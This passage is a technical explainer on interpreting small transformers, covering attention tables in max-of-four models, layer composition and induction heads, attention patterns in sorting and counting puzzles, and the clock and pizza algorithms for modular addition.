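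A large first singular value isn't enough to establish this reading. A 64-by-64 table with 1,000 in every entry has a singular value of 64,000 but no effect on attention, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Here the large value does reflect a real slope. If the unit vector $v_1$ were a straight line centred on zero, it would rise by 0.00677 per token. The score would then rise by $7{,}800 \times 0.1243 \times 0.00677 / \sqrt{32}$, or about 1.16, per token, which is close to the measured average.

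The rows aren't identical, however. Gross and colleagues note light and dark bands in the picture of the main model's QK table, which mean some query tokens focus on large numbers better than others. In that model, the score rises by an average of 1.22 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The OV table nearly copies: its diagonal entries are on average about 21.7 above the rest of their row. Tests for copying can disagree, however. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors it doesn't rotate. Copying should make these positive, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models copy. But they warn that a matrix can pass the test and still lower some tokens' own logits. For example, $\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other's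 by 2.

For a small table, it is simpler to check whether each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. In the max-of-four models, this holds for tokens above a threshold that averages about 6.6. In the main model it fails for tokens 0 to 5, so if that model attended fully to a 3, for example, the head would give another answer a higher score than 3.

These failures reduce accuracy only slightly because a small number is rarely the largest of four. Suppose copying fails for the seven tokens from 0 to 6. Only $7^4$ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences have one of them as their maximum, so these tokens can explain at most about a fifth of each model's roughly 13,400 errors.

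Most of the other errors probably occur when the maximum's margin over another number is small. In the input 52, 51, 51, 51, for example, the 52 gets 3.44 times as much attention as each 51, but because there are three 51s, it receives only about 53% of the total. With average OV entries, its margin over 51 is about 1.5, so the direct path's entries, typically about 2.5, are enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues also found a weak diagonal pattern in the direct path, which slightly favours the last token as the answer. This is a mild form of the fault in the constructed example. The direct path also favours large numbers, which makes sense because they are more often the maximum.

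Uneven entries in the OV table also matter. In the main model, attending fully to the largest number puts the right logit at least 7 above every other for about 96% of sequences. But attending fully to a smaller number can typically favour some wrong answer over another logit by about 43. If the smaller number is one below the maximum, it gets 1/3.44 as much attention, which shrinks the 43 to about 13 on the same scale, still more than 7. If it is three below, the 43 shrinks to about 1. The description "attend to the largest and copy it" is therefore most reliable when the largest number has a clear lead.

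The choice of input domain affects how often close contests occur. The Alignment Research Center (2024) studied a similar one-layer, one-head model but counted only inputs in which all the numbers are different, which excludes 52, 51, 51, 51. The closest remaining contest has the form 52, 51, 50, 49, where the average figures give a margin of about 11.

The position terms hardly matter. Entries in the QK position term average 0.31, enough to change the attention on a token by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3.44 for a step of one in the token's value. When Gross and colleagues set this term to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. They conclude that attention depends on the tokens' values and not on their order.

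That is a good approximation, but the near-equal accuracies don't prove that every answer stayed the same. Removing the position term may have corrected some answers and spoiled others, most likely where the top candidates scored nearly the same. Running both versions on every input would show whether any answers changed. Gross and colleagues also used their interpretation to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

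### Biases and layer normalisation

Many transformers add biases, fixed vectors $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $b_V$, to the queries, keys and values. With biases, the dot product of a query from $x$ and a key from $y_j$ has four terms:

$$xW_QW_K^\top y_j^\top + b_QW_K^\top y_j^\top + xW_Qb_K^\top + b_Qb_K^\top$$

The last two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. They are also the only terms that contain the key bias, which is why *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) concludes that models can do without it. The query bias, in the second term, does have an effect, because it adds a fixed amount to each key token's score whatever the query. This adds the same row to every row of the QK table.

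In the max-of-four models, nearly the whole QK table consists of one repeated row, which a query bias alone could produce. These models have no biases, but the position vector $P_n$ is part of every query and can have the same effect. Similarly, *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* shows that a model without normalisation can recover the effect of a query bias if its residual vectors contain a constant direction.

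The value bias adds the same vector, $b_VW_O$, to the head's output wherever the head attends, because attention weights add up to 1. In a one-layer attention-only model, this adds the fixed list $b_VW_OU$ to the logits.

Layer normalisation is harder to remove. It applies the following formula to each residual vector before a layer reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)} \odot g + b$$

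Here $\mathrm{sd}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned vector $g$ are both fixed matrix multiplications, so Elhage and colleagues fold them into the next weight matrix and treat $b$ as another bias. Only the division by $\mathrm{sd}(x)$ still depends on the input.

This isn't a serious problem for the first attention layer, because the residual vector depends only on the token and its position. With 64 tokens and four positions, there are 256 such vectors, and we can normalise them all in advance. The scores are then exact, but they no longer split neatly into a token part and a position part, since both affect the standard deviation.

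The normalisation before the unembedding depends on the whole input. It divides the contributions of the OV table and the direct path by the same number, so we can still compare them on a single input. We can't directly compare contributions between inputs, because each input has its own divisor, and the bias term $bU$ isn't divided. If we can try every input, we can record each input's divisor in an extra column of the complete input-output map.

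### Two layers

The heads in a single layer all read the same residual stream, so their effects on the logits add up. A head in a second layer also reads what the first layer wrote. To see how this affects the tables, we can take one head in each layer and leave out positions, biases and normalisation. Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, let $a_{ik}$ be the first head's attention from position $i$ to $k$, and let $B = W_VW_O$ for that head. After the first layer, the residual vector at $i$ is $x_i + \sum_k a_{ik}x_kB$.

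If $W = W_QW_K^\top$ for the second head, its score from $i$ to $j$, before division by $\sqrt d$, is

$$x_iWx_j^\top + \sum_k a_{ik}\,x_kBWx_j^\top + \sum_l a_{jl}\,x_iWB^\top x_l^\top + \sum_{k,l}a_{ik}a_{jl}\,x_kBWB^\top x_l^\top$$

The first term is an ordinary QK table. In the second term, the first head has changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third it has changed the key (K-composition), and in the fourth, both. Each term still comes from a fixed table of token pairs, but the first head's attention determines how much each entry counts. The score between two positions therefore depends on other tokens as well as the two at those positions.

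The first head can also change what the second head copies, which is called V-composition. Together, the two heads act like an extra head with its own attention pattern and OV table. A one-layer model needs three token tables, while a model with two layers of one head each needs nine: one for the first head's scores, four for the second head's scores, and four for the logits.

K-composition lets a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the input is "a b c a" and the next token should be b. The first head copies each token to the position after it, so the position of b holds a record that a came before. The second head's query at the final a matches that record, so the head attends to b, and its OV table copies b. Elhage and colleagues found such "induction heads" in a two-layer language model.

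To find which heads compose, they multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices. Their first published diagram showed K-composition with only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. They later found a bug in the library they had written for these calculations. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

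Two recent puzzles show why a task may need a second layer. In *Max of List* (2026), Bau Lab challenged readers to work out how two attention-only models find the largest number in a list. The first model has one layer and a token for each number from 0 to 9, so it may work much like the max-of-four models. The second has two layers and handles numbers from 0 to 99, with separate tokens for the tens and ones digits.

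Suppose the second model has to choose between 47 and 52. A head that ranked the ones digits by their own values would pick the 7, but the correct answer ends in 2. A first-layer head could solve this by copying each tens digit to the position of its ones digit, so that the second head's key for the 2 also contains the 5. If the trained model works this way, the scores in its K-composition table should rise with the tens digit.

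## Reading attention patterns across the whole domain

In a one-layer model, the weights fix the score between two tokens, but the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens in the sequence. In a max-of-four model where each step up in value multiplies attention by 3.44, a 50 gets nearly all the attention if the other three numbers are much smaller. If one of those numbers becomes a 51, the 50's score stays the same, but its share of attention falls to 1/(1 + 3.44), or about 23%. If the number becomes a 52 instead, the share falls to about 8%.

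A head's attention pattern is the table of its attention weights on one input, with a row for each query position. For a one-layer model, the QK table and position term are enough to calculate every pattern without running the model. With a second layer, it is easier to run the model and record the patterns.

### Collecting and grouping the patterns

If we can enumerate the domain, we can save every head's attention pattern for every input alongside the logits. We then group the rows by query token, and within each group by which other tokens are present. A reading such as "attend to the largest number" predicts what each group should look like, and the groups that look different are exceptions to the reading. We then need to combine each attention weight with the attended token's row in the OV table.

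Reading attention patterns across the whole domain can reveal exceptions, as a small sorting model shows. At a 2023 machine-learning bootcamp, Qi and Zhong trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 14. The model writes the sorted list one number at a time, using the number it has just written as the next query. Its QK table favours numbers larger than the query, especially the smallest of them, and its OV table copies the number attended to. After writing a 4, the model should therefore attend to the next larger number in the list and copy it.

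The model correctly sorts all 3,003 possible sets of ten numbers, but the reading fails for some of them. Since only five numbers are missing from any set, the gap between neighbours is never more than 6. In the nine sets with a gap of exactly 6, the model gives more attention to the number it has just written than to the right answer. One of these sets (0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14) produced the model's highest loss.

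Qi and Zhong suggest that the model gets these sets right because it saw all nine in training. That may explain why it learned the right answers, but not which part of the model outweighs the misplaced attention. The direct path could do so by lowering the logit of the current number. Their test also didn't cover all 3.6 million orderings of each set, so it relies on their finding that the positions of the unsorted numbers hardly affect attention.

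An attention pattern alone doesn't show whether a head makes the attended token more or less likely as the answer, so the OV table is needed too. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer models with two heads to sort ten numbers from 0 to 50. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were about 4.7 apart on average, the heads divided the number range between them, and each copied the numbers in its own part. When the average gap was about 2.2, one head copied and the other developed a negative OV diagonal, so attending to a number lowered that number's logit. The suppressing head nevertheless made the model more confident in its answers.

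### Attention to the start token

Many models place a special start token before every input. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head whose usual target is missing must attend to something else. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token is suited to receiving this attention in a model with a causal mask. Every later position can attend to it, and later tokens never change its vector because it can attend only to itself.

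*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes such attention as a resting state. The start token often gets a large share of the attention but has a value vector close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing. The survey also covers a modified softmax that lets the weights add up to less than 1, which reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. This suggests that most of that attention was there only because standard softmax weights must add up to 1.

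Researchers disagree about the start token's role. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one study that treats it as a null position and another that treats it as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. In a one-layer model, we can check the start token's row in the OV table. If the entries are all nearly equal, attending to the start token has almost no effect on the answer.

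In another of Qi and Zhong's sorting models, the start token has a large effect. This model sorts lists of up to ten digits, with repeats allowed, and has no causal mask. It outputs the whole sorted list at once. For place $k$ in the sorted list, counting from 0, its logit for digit $x$ roughly follows

$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

where the $a_i$ are the digits in the input. The sum comes from attending almost equally to all the digits. The last term comes from the start token, which raises the logits of larger digits and gets more attention at later places in the list.

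Going from $x$ to $x+1$ changes $f_k$ by $k + 0.5$ minus the number of list items that are $x$ or less, so $f_k$ rises up to the correct digit and then falls. For the list (7, 2) and $k = 1$, $f_1$ is 3 at $x = 2$, 5.5 at $x = 7$ and 5 at $x = 8$, so the answer is 7. Without the start token's term, every place in the list would get the same answer.

The fit isn't perfect. The digit 9 gets less attention than the others, and for the first place in the list the model attends more to small digits. The model passed its first tests but failed on two of a million further lists. In one, it sorted a 0 and seven 9s as 0, 5 and six 9s. Only 184,755 lists are possible if order is ignored. Testing each once would have taken fewer runs, but it could have missed failures that depend on order.

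### Averages that hide two behaviours

Researchers often publish an attention head's average pattern over many inputs, but that average may not resemble the head's pattern on any single input. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model small enough to show how this happens. The task is a simplified version of indirect object identification, in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Here the model sees a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, and has to output the name that appears only once. The answer is John after "John Mary Mary" and Mary after "John Mary John".

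With six names, there are 30 ordered pairs and two choices for which one repeats, which makes 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all 60. The model's perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence of how it would handle new sequences, but a researcher can look at every attention pattern it produces.

The model has one layer with two heads and no feed-forward layer. From the marker, the first head attends to the first two names. Splitting the sequences by which name repeats shows that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it. Averaged over all sequences, the second head's attention is spread over all three names, so it seems to have no clear role. If it always split its attention equally between its two names, the average would be a half on the third name and a quarter on each of the others, a pattern that would not occur in any individual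 sequence.

This rule still doesn't explain the answer, because the second head attends to both the right name and the wrong one. So Adhikari looked at each head's output. The first head's output is closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's is closest to the right name's direction minus the wrong one's. Adding (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which favors the right name. This split between the heads is only approximate, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

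Two further experiments support this account. When Adhikari gave all the names the same averaged embedding, the first head's pattern did not change, so the pattern depends on position and not on which names appear. A model with only one head attended about equally to the first two names and gave each a probability of about 50%.

### Counting distinct symbols

*Count Unique Tokens*, Bau Lab's puzzle for May 2026, has far too many possible inputs for anyone to look at every attention pattern. The model reads ten letters, each from a to j, and predicts how many of them are different. It has 9,600 parameters in two layers of four heads, with no position vectors. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) identifies two counting strategies that split the computation differently between attention and the feed-forward layer. The puzzle model has no feed-forward layer,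 so it has to count with attention alone.

Softmax makes it easy for a head to discard the number of times a token appears. If a first-layer head attends only to a's, it writes the average of their value vectors. Without position vectors, all the a's have the same value vector, so one a has the same effect as five.

One solver's write-up, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, proposes that the model divides the symbols into four groups and that a different second-layer head counts each group. For two of the groups, the first-layer heads do the preparation, and their targets depend on the query token:

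| First-layer head | Target from symbols other than b and f | Target from the answer marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | i |
| 1 | h | j |
| 2 | d | c |
| 3 | g | e |

An average over all query positions would mix the two columns.

Once an a has appeared, head 0 attends fully to it from every later symbol except b and f. The other three heads do the same for h, d and g. Later positions therefore record which of these four symbols have appeared, and the last position without a b or f has the complete record. Second-layer head 2 attends more to later positions and adds one to the count for each symbol in the record.

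The first layer copies information about the symbols c, e, i and j to the answer marker, where it changes the query for the second layer. When none of the four is present, second-layer head 3 attends strongly to the start token, which pushes the answer towards low counts. The dot product between the marker's query and the start token's key is 19.2 with none present, then 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 as their number rises from one to four. Each extra symbol weakens this push and so raises the answer by about one. The first symbol lowers the dot product by 7.6 and each later one by only about 2.7, so softmax and the head's output have to turn these unequal steps into roughly equal steps in the answer.

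In the first layer, the symbol b attends only to itself or the start token, and no other symbol attends to b, so b has a distinctive residual vector. Second-layer head 0 attends to b if it is present and to the start token if not, and the difference between the two outputs adds one to the count.

**The symbol f.** Second-layer head 1 works in a similar way, except that it attends to d, g or h when f is absent. This rule doesn't cover the roughly 60 million sequences that contain none of those four symbols. Grouping the attention patterns by which symbols are present would show where the head attends in these sequences.

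To test the division into groups, the solver replaced each second-layer head's output with an average. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing that head's symbols and stayed at 100% on sequences without them. The predicted count fell by roughly the number of different symbols from the head's group in the sequence, as the reading implies. The average presumably came from sequences without the group's symbols, since an average over random sequences would already include much of their contribution. About 65% of random sequences contain a b, for example.

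The solver also forced second-layer head 2 to attend to a single position. Accuracy was 1.000 when that was the last position without a b or f, and 0.002 when it was the first such position. This is good evidence that the last such position holds the full record and the first doesn't. It doesn't show that the head attends only to the last one when its attention isn't forced. If the head only favours later positions, it may be mixing full records with partial ones.

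All of this evidence comes from samples of the $10^{10}$ possible sequences. These sequences fall into 1,023 groups by which symbols they contain, and testing each group separately would be more thorough than testing random sequences. Ten of the groups contain just one sequence each, such as ten a's in a row, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. Running the model on the whole domain is also realistic, since each input takes a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations and one graphics processor could probably finish within a day.

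### The case against trusting patterns

Early researchers often treated attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the field came to treat them as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. One of the strongest arguments for this caution comes from the simple task of matching brackets.

In a bracket language, "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The obvious way to predict the next closing bracket is to keep a stack of open brackets and close the most recent one. A transformer that did this might attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, one-head models on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. Most of the models didn't have this attention pattern, though all of them predicted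 closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy.

The patterns also varied greatly between training runs. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between the resulting second-layer patterns on the same input. The average was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth.

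They also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate the language while attending equally to every position. It can give each opening bracket a vector and the matching closing bracket the opposite vector. In "([]", the vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only the vector for "(". The feed-forward layer then finds the deepest remaining bracket and predicts its partner. The construction needs a start token, because otherwise equal attention would give the same result for a sequence and for that sequence written twice.

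In this construction, the vectors that the head writes contain information about brackets but the attention pattern doesn't, so examining the two together would reveal the cancellation. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component in isolation. They also prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share a given weight matrix. They say their results don't rule out understanding a particular model by studying how its parts work together.

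A tidy attention pattern can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues also trained a one-layer model to copy bracket sequences, which it did with over 90% accuracy. The model seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which doesn't help it copy opening ones, but it can copy through the residual stream without using attention. A tidy pattern is arguably more worrying than a messy one, because a researcher has less reason to question it.

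More recent work on sorting also shows that attention patterns can mislead. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that two-layer models differing only in their random starting weights learned different algorithms. Removing the second layer's attention had no effect on some models and reduced the accuracy of the others to about zero. In the unaffected models, the first layer sometimes attended most to the wrong number, yet the answer was still right. The researchers suspect that attention picks out a few candidates and the feed-forward layers select the answer from these.

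The models that relied on one layer of attention also scored perfectly on random lists but couldn't sort shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, which are very rare in a random sample. Grouping inputs by the gaps between their numbers would expose the failure.

Attention patterns can still lead to a correct algorithm. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) trained a transformer on the zeta map, a known rule that turns each balanced sequence of up and down steps into another. Such sequences are equivalent to balanced brackets of a single type. The model has one encoder layer, which reads the input, and one decoder layer, which writes the output, with one attention head. There are 742,900 possible inputs of the length they studied.

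When the decoder starts writing, it attends to the highest points in the input, then often moves right through the down steps that follow. It gives no attention to up steps, and blocking attention to them hardly changed its accuracy. Huang and colleagues turned these observations into an explicit algorithm and proved that it computes the zeta map, apart from a reversal in how the sequence is written.

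The proof doesn't establish that the model runs the algorithm. Huang and colleagues describe the model as running a "fuzzy" version. The algorithm needs the exact height at each step, but a linear readout of the encoder's vectors recovers the height with only 84% accuracy.

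## Reading the feed-forward layer, with modular addition as the example

The tables for attention work because, once we know the attention weights, each token's effect on the logits adds to the effects of the others. We can't make such tables for a feed-forward layer, because each of its neurons adds up its inputs and then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose token a contributes 2 to a neuron's input and token b contributes −3. The neuron's activation is 2 with a alone, but 0 with b alone or with both. The effect of a therefore depends on whether b is present, and a table with one row per token can't record that.

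When every input can be tried, a researcher can record each neuron's activation on all of them. If the inputs are pairs of numbers, each neuron's activations form a grid. Only the ReLU step needs this treatment. Everything after it is linear, so multiplying the layer's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a fixed table of each neuron's effect on each logit. The grids record the activations completely but don't explain them, so the next step is to look for a simple formula that reproduces them.

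One small transformer subtracts two-digit numbers and writes the sign of the answer before the digits. Many of its 512 neurons have an input close to a straight-line function of $a - b$. ReLU cuts off the side where $a$ is larger, so these neurons respond only when the answer is negative, raising the logit of the minus sign and lowering that of the plus sign. Otherwise the model writes the plus sign by default. Replacing every neuron's input with its best straight-line fit reduces the accuracy of the sign only from 98.5% to 97.9%. The fit ignores the waves that many of the neurons also contain, which probably help to produce the digits.

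### Addition as rotation

The best-known example can be explained entirely in terms of waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. The model has residual vectors of 128 numbers, four attention heads, 512 neurons, no layer normalisation, and about 227,000 parameters in total. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could add the unseen pairs. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

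According to their reading, the model turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, as follows:

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ likewise, for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number.
2. Attention and the feed-forward layer multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. If $A$ stands for $w_k a$ and $B$ for $w_k b$, the cosine is $\cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$ and the sine is $\sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$.
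3. The output matrices turn the result into a logit for each possible answer $c$, proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and add up the frequencies.

The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. There is no separate step for reducing the sum modulo 113, because adding 113 to a number changes its angle by a whole number of full turns.

The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1, is small enough to work by hand. With $k = 2$, each step of one is an angle of $720°/7$, or about 102.9°. The number 3 then has cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782, and 5 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The formulas give

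$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (0.623)(-0.901) - (-0.782)(0.434) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.782)(-0.901) + (0.623)(0.434) \approx 0.97$$

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 1. The logits are in the top row of this table, and the other rows show what a second frequency adds.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from $k = 2$ | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
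| Logit from $k = 1$ | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer with a margin of 0.38. The two frequencies have different highest-scoring wrong answers, so adding them raises the margin to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015. For instance, an answer off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 at $k = 14$, but −0.990 at $k = 35$, so using both frequencies rules it out.

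### The evidence for the reading

The main tool for finding these waves is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers is a constant plus a cosine and a sine wave at each of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding matrix, treating each of its 128 columns as a list indexed by token. Only six of the 56 frequencies had waves of substantial size, and later parts of the model made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

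The same five frequencies account for nearly all of the table from neurons to logits, which has 113 rows and 512 columns. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the table with an error under 0.55% of its size. Each pattern corresponds to one weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Over the full grid of inputs, the weighted sum for the cosine at frequency 14 is roughly 44.6 times the product of the two numbers' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. The two coefficients are almost equal, as the formula for $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ requires. A multiple of that cosine explains 93.2% of the weighted sum's variance across the grid. For the other nine patterns, the figure is between 93.5% and 98.2%.

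For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation grid. Each of these neurons also affects the logits almost entirely at its own frequency.

To check whether the model depends on these patterns, the researchers replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

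| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove those ten patterns | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |

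This is strong evidence that the ten patterns carry the answer. Four more models with different random starting weights gave similar results, with three or four frequencies each. But several of the simplified versions perform better than the original, so they aren't exact copies of it. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits, and the remaining 5% slightly worsens performance overall.

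The researchers also applied this reading to earlier stages of training. When they kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss began to fall after about 1,400 passes, long before the full model could add unseen pairs. The model had been building the general method while still relying on memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism during training.

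### Where the multiplication happens

Cosines and sines of separate numbers are easy to store in an embedding, but their products need a nonlinear step. Attention can provide one. The equals sign gives itself almost no attention, so each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to $a$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)$, plus a similar term with sines. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are what the head would write when attending fully to each number, then, leaving out the sines, it writes

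$$\tfrac12(v_a + v_b) + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)(v_a - v_b)$$

When $v_a$ contains $\cos wa$, and $v_b$ contains $\cos wb$, the last part contains the product $\cos wa \cos wb$.

Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, and they write nearly the same thing for each token. Their products therefore cancel, leaving roughly $v_a + v_b$ at all five frequencies. If this description is right, attention supplies few of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, and the feed-forward layer has to compute them from a plain sum. The fitted formulas don't explain how it does this, because they describe each neuron's activation without deriving it from the neuron's input.

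### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* uses the name "clock algorithm" for the reading above and compares it with a method that needs no multiplication by attention. That method occurs in a transformer whose attention is constant, so the feed-forward layer always receives a plain sum or average of the two embeddings. Both models add modulo 59.

The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. By a standard identity, it is

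$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so it lies on a line at half the angle needed for $a+b$. All pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, and the model has to work out which line it is, like finding the right slice of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives the answer, and absolute values can do this approximately, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two neurons can make an absolute value, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting logits are proportional to

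$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The four ways of making 1 modulo 7, again with $k = 2$, show the effect:

| Pair | Clock margin | Extra factor | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 2 + 6 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 0 + 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
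| 3 + 5 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The algorithms give the same answers, so only their margins distinguish them. The pizza algorithm's margin is smallest when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

The constant-attention model showed this pattern clearly. After the researchers reduced its embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. With that one circle, the model got 32.8% of all sums right and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. In the full model, circles at other frequencies compensate where one circle is weak.

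The researchers also compared how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the embeddings, so both responses should be the same, while multiplication generally makes them differ. The average similarity was 99% in the constant-attention model and 33% in the ordinary transformer. When the researchers mixed constant and learned attention, the measurements switched from pizza-like to clock-like as the share of learned attention rose.

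Neither description covers every model the researchers trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that met the strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left these for later study.

### The feed-forward layer as an integral

The pizza account relied on running the feed-forward layer on every input to show that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how hundreds of neurons together produce this doubling. They studied transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59, focusing on one model with 512 neurons and four main frequencies.

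Each neuron responds mostly to a wave at one frequency, shifted by some angle $\phi$, called its phase. Its effect on the logits is a wave at the same frequency, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases of the different neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve, and the exact area is

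$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the clock formula. The factor that depends on $a-b$ is the same for every neuron at that frequency, so it multiplies the whole integral.

Even eight neurons give a decent approximation. If their phases are 45° apart, pairs of them form the absolute values used in the pizza algorithm. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, they produce an angle of about 100.2° instead of the correct 102.9°, which is easily close enough to identify 1 as the answer. The trained model has far more neurons for each frequency, and its average error over all inputs is between 3% and 5% relative to the true integral.

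Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 more models. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 models each use several frequencies, which gives 358 combinations of model and frequency. For 82% of these combinations, all the measured integration errors were below 10%, so the integral describes most of these models well.

They also found a puzzle. When they fitted the logits of their main model, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%, even though constant attention can't multiply the inputs. The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This adds a term to the logits proportional to

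$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the pizza factor is 0.22, the new factor $-\cos(w(a-b))$ is +0.90 and strengthens the correct answer. For 4 + 4, where the pizza factor is 1, the new factor is −1 and weakens the correct answer. This evens out the margins, and the logits come to resemble those of a clock.

This also explains the apparent conflict with the earlier 99% and 75%. Reducing the embeddings to one circle removes the doubled frequency and exposes the pizza pattern. Someone who looked only at the full logits would probably have called this model a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* notes the extra circles but concludes that they contribute little to the final predictions. It gives the accuracy with only the three main circles as 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another, compared with 100% with all six.

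### One algorithm or two

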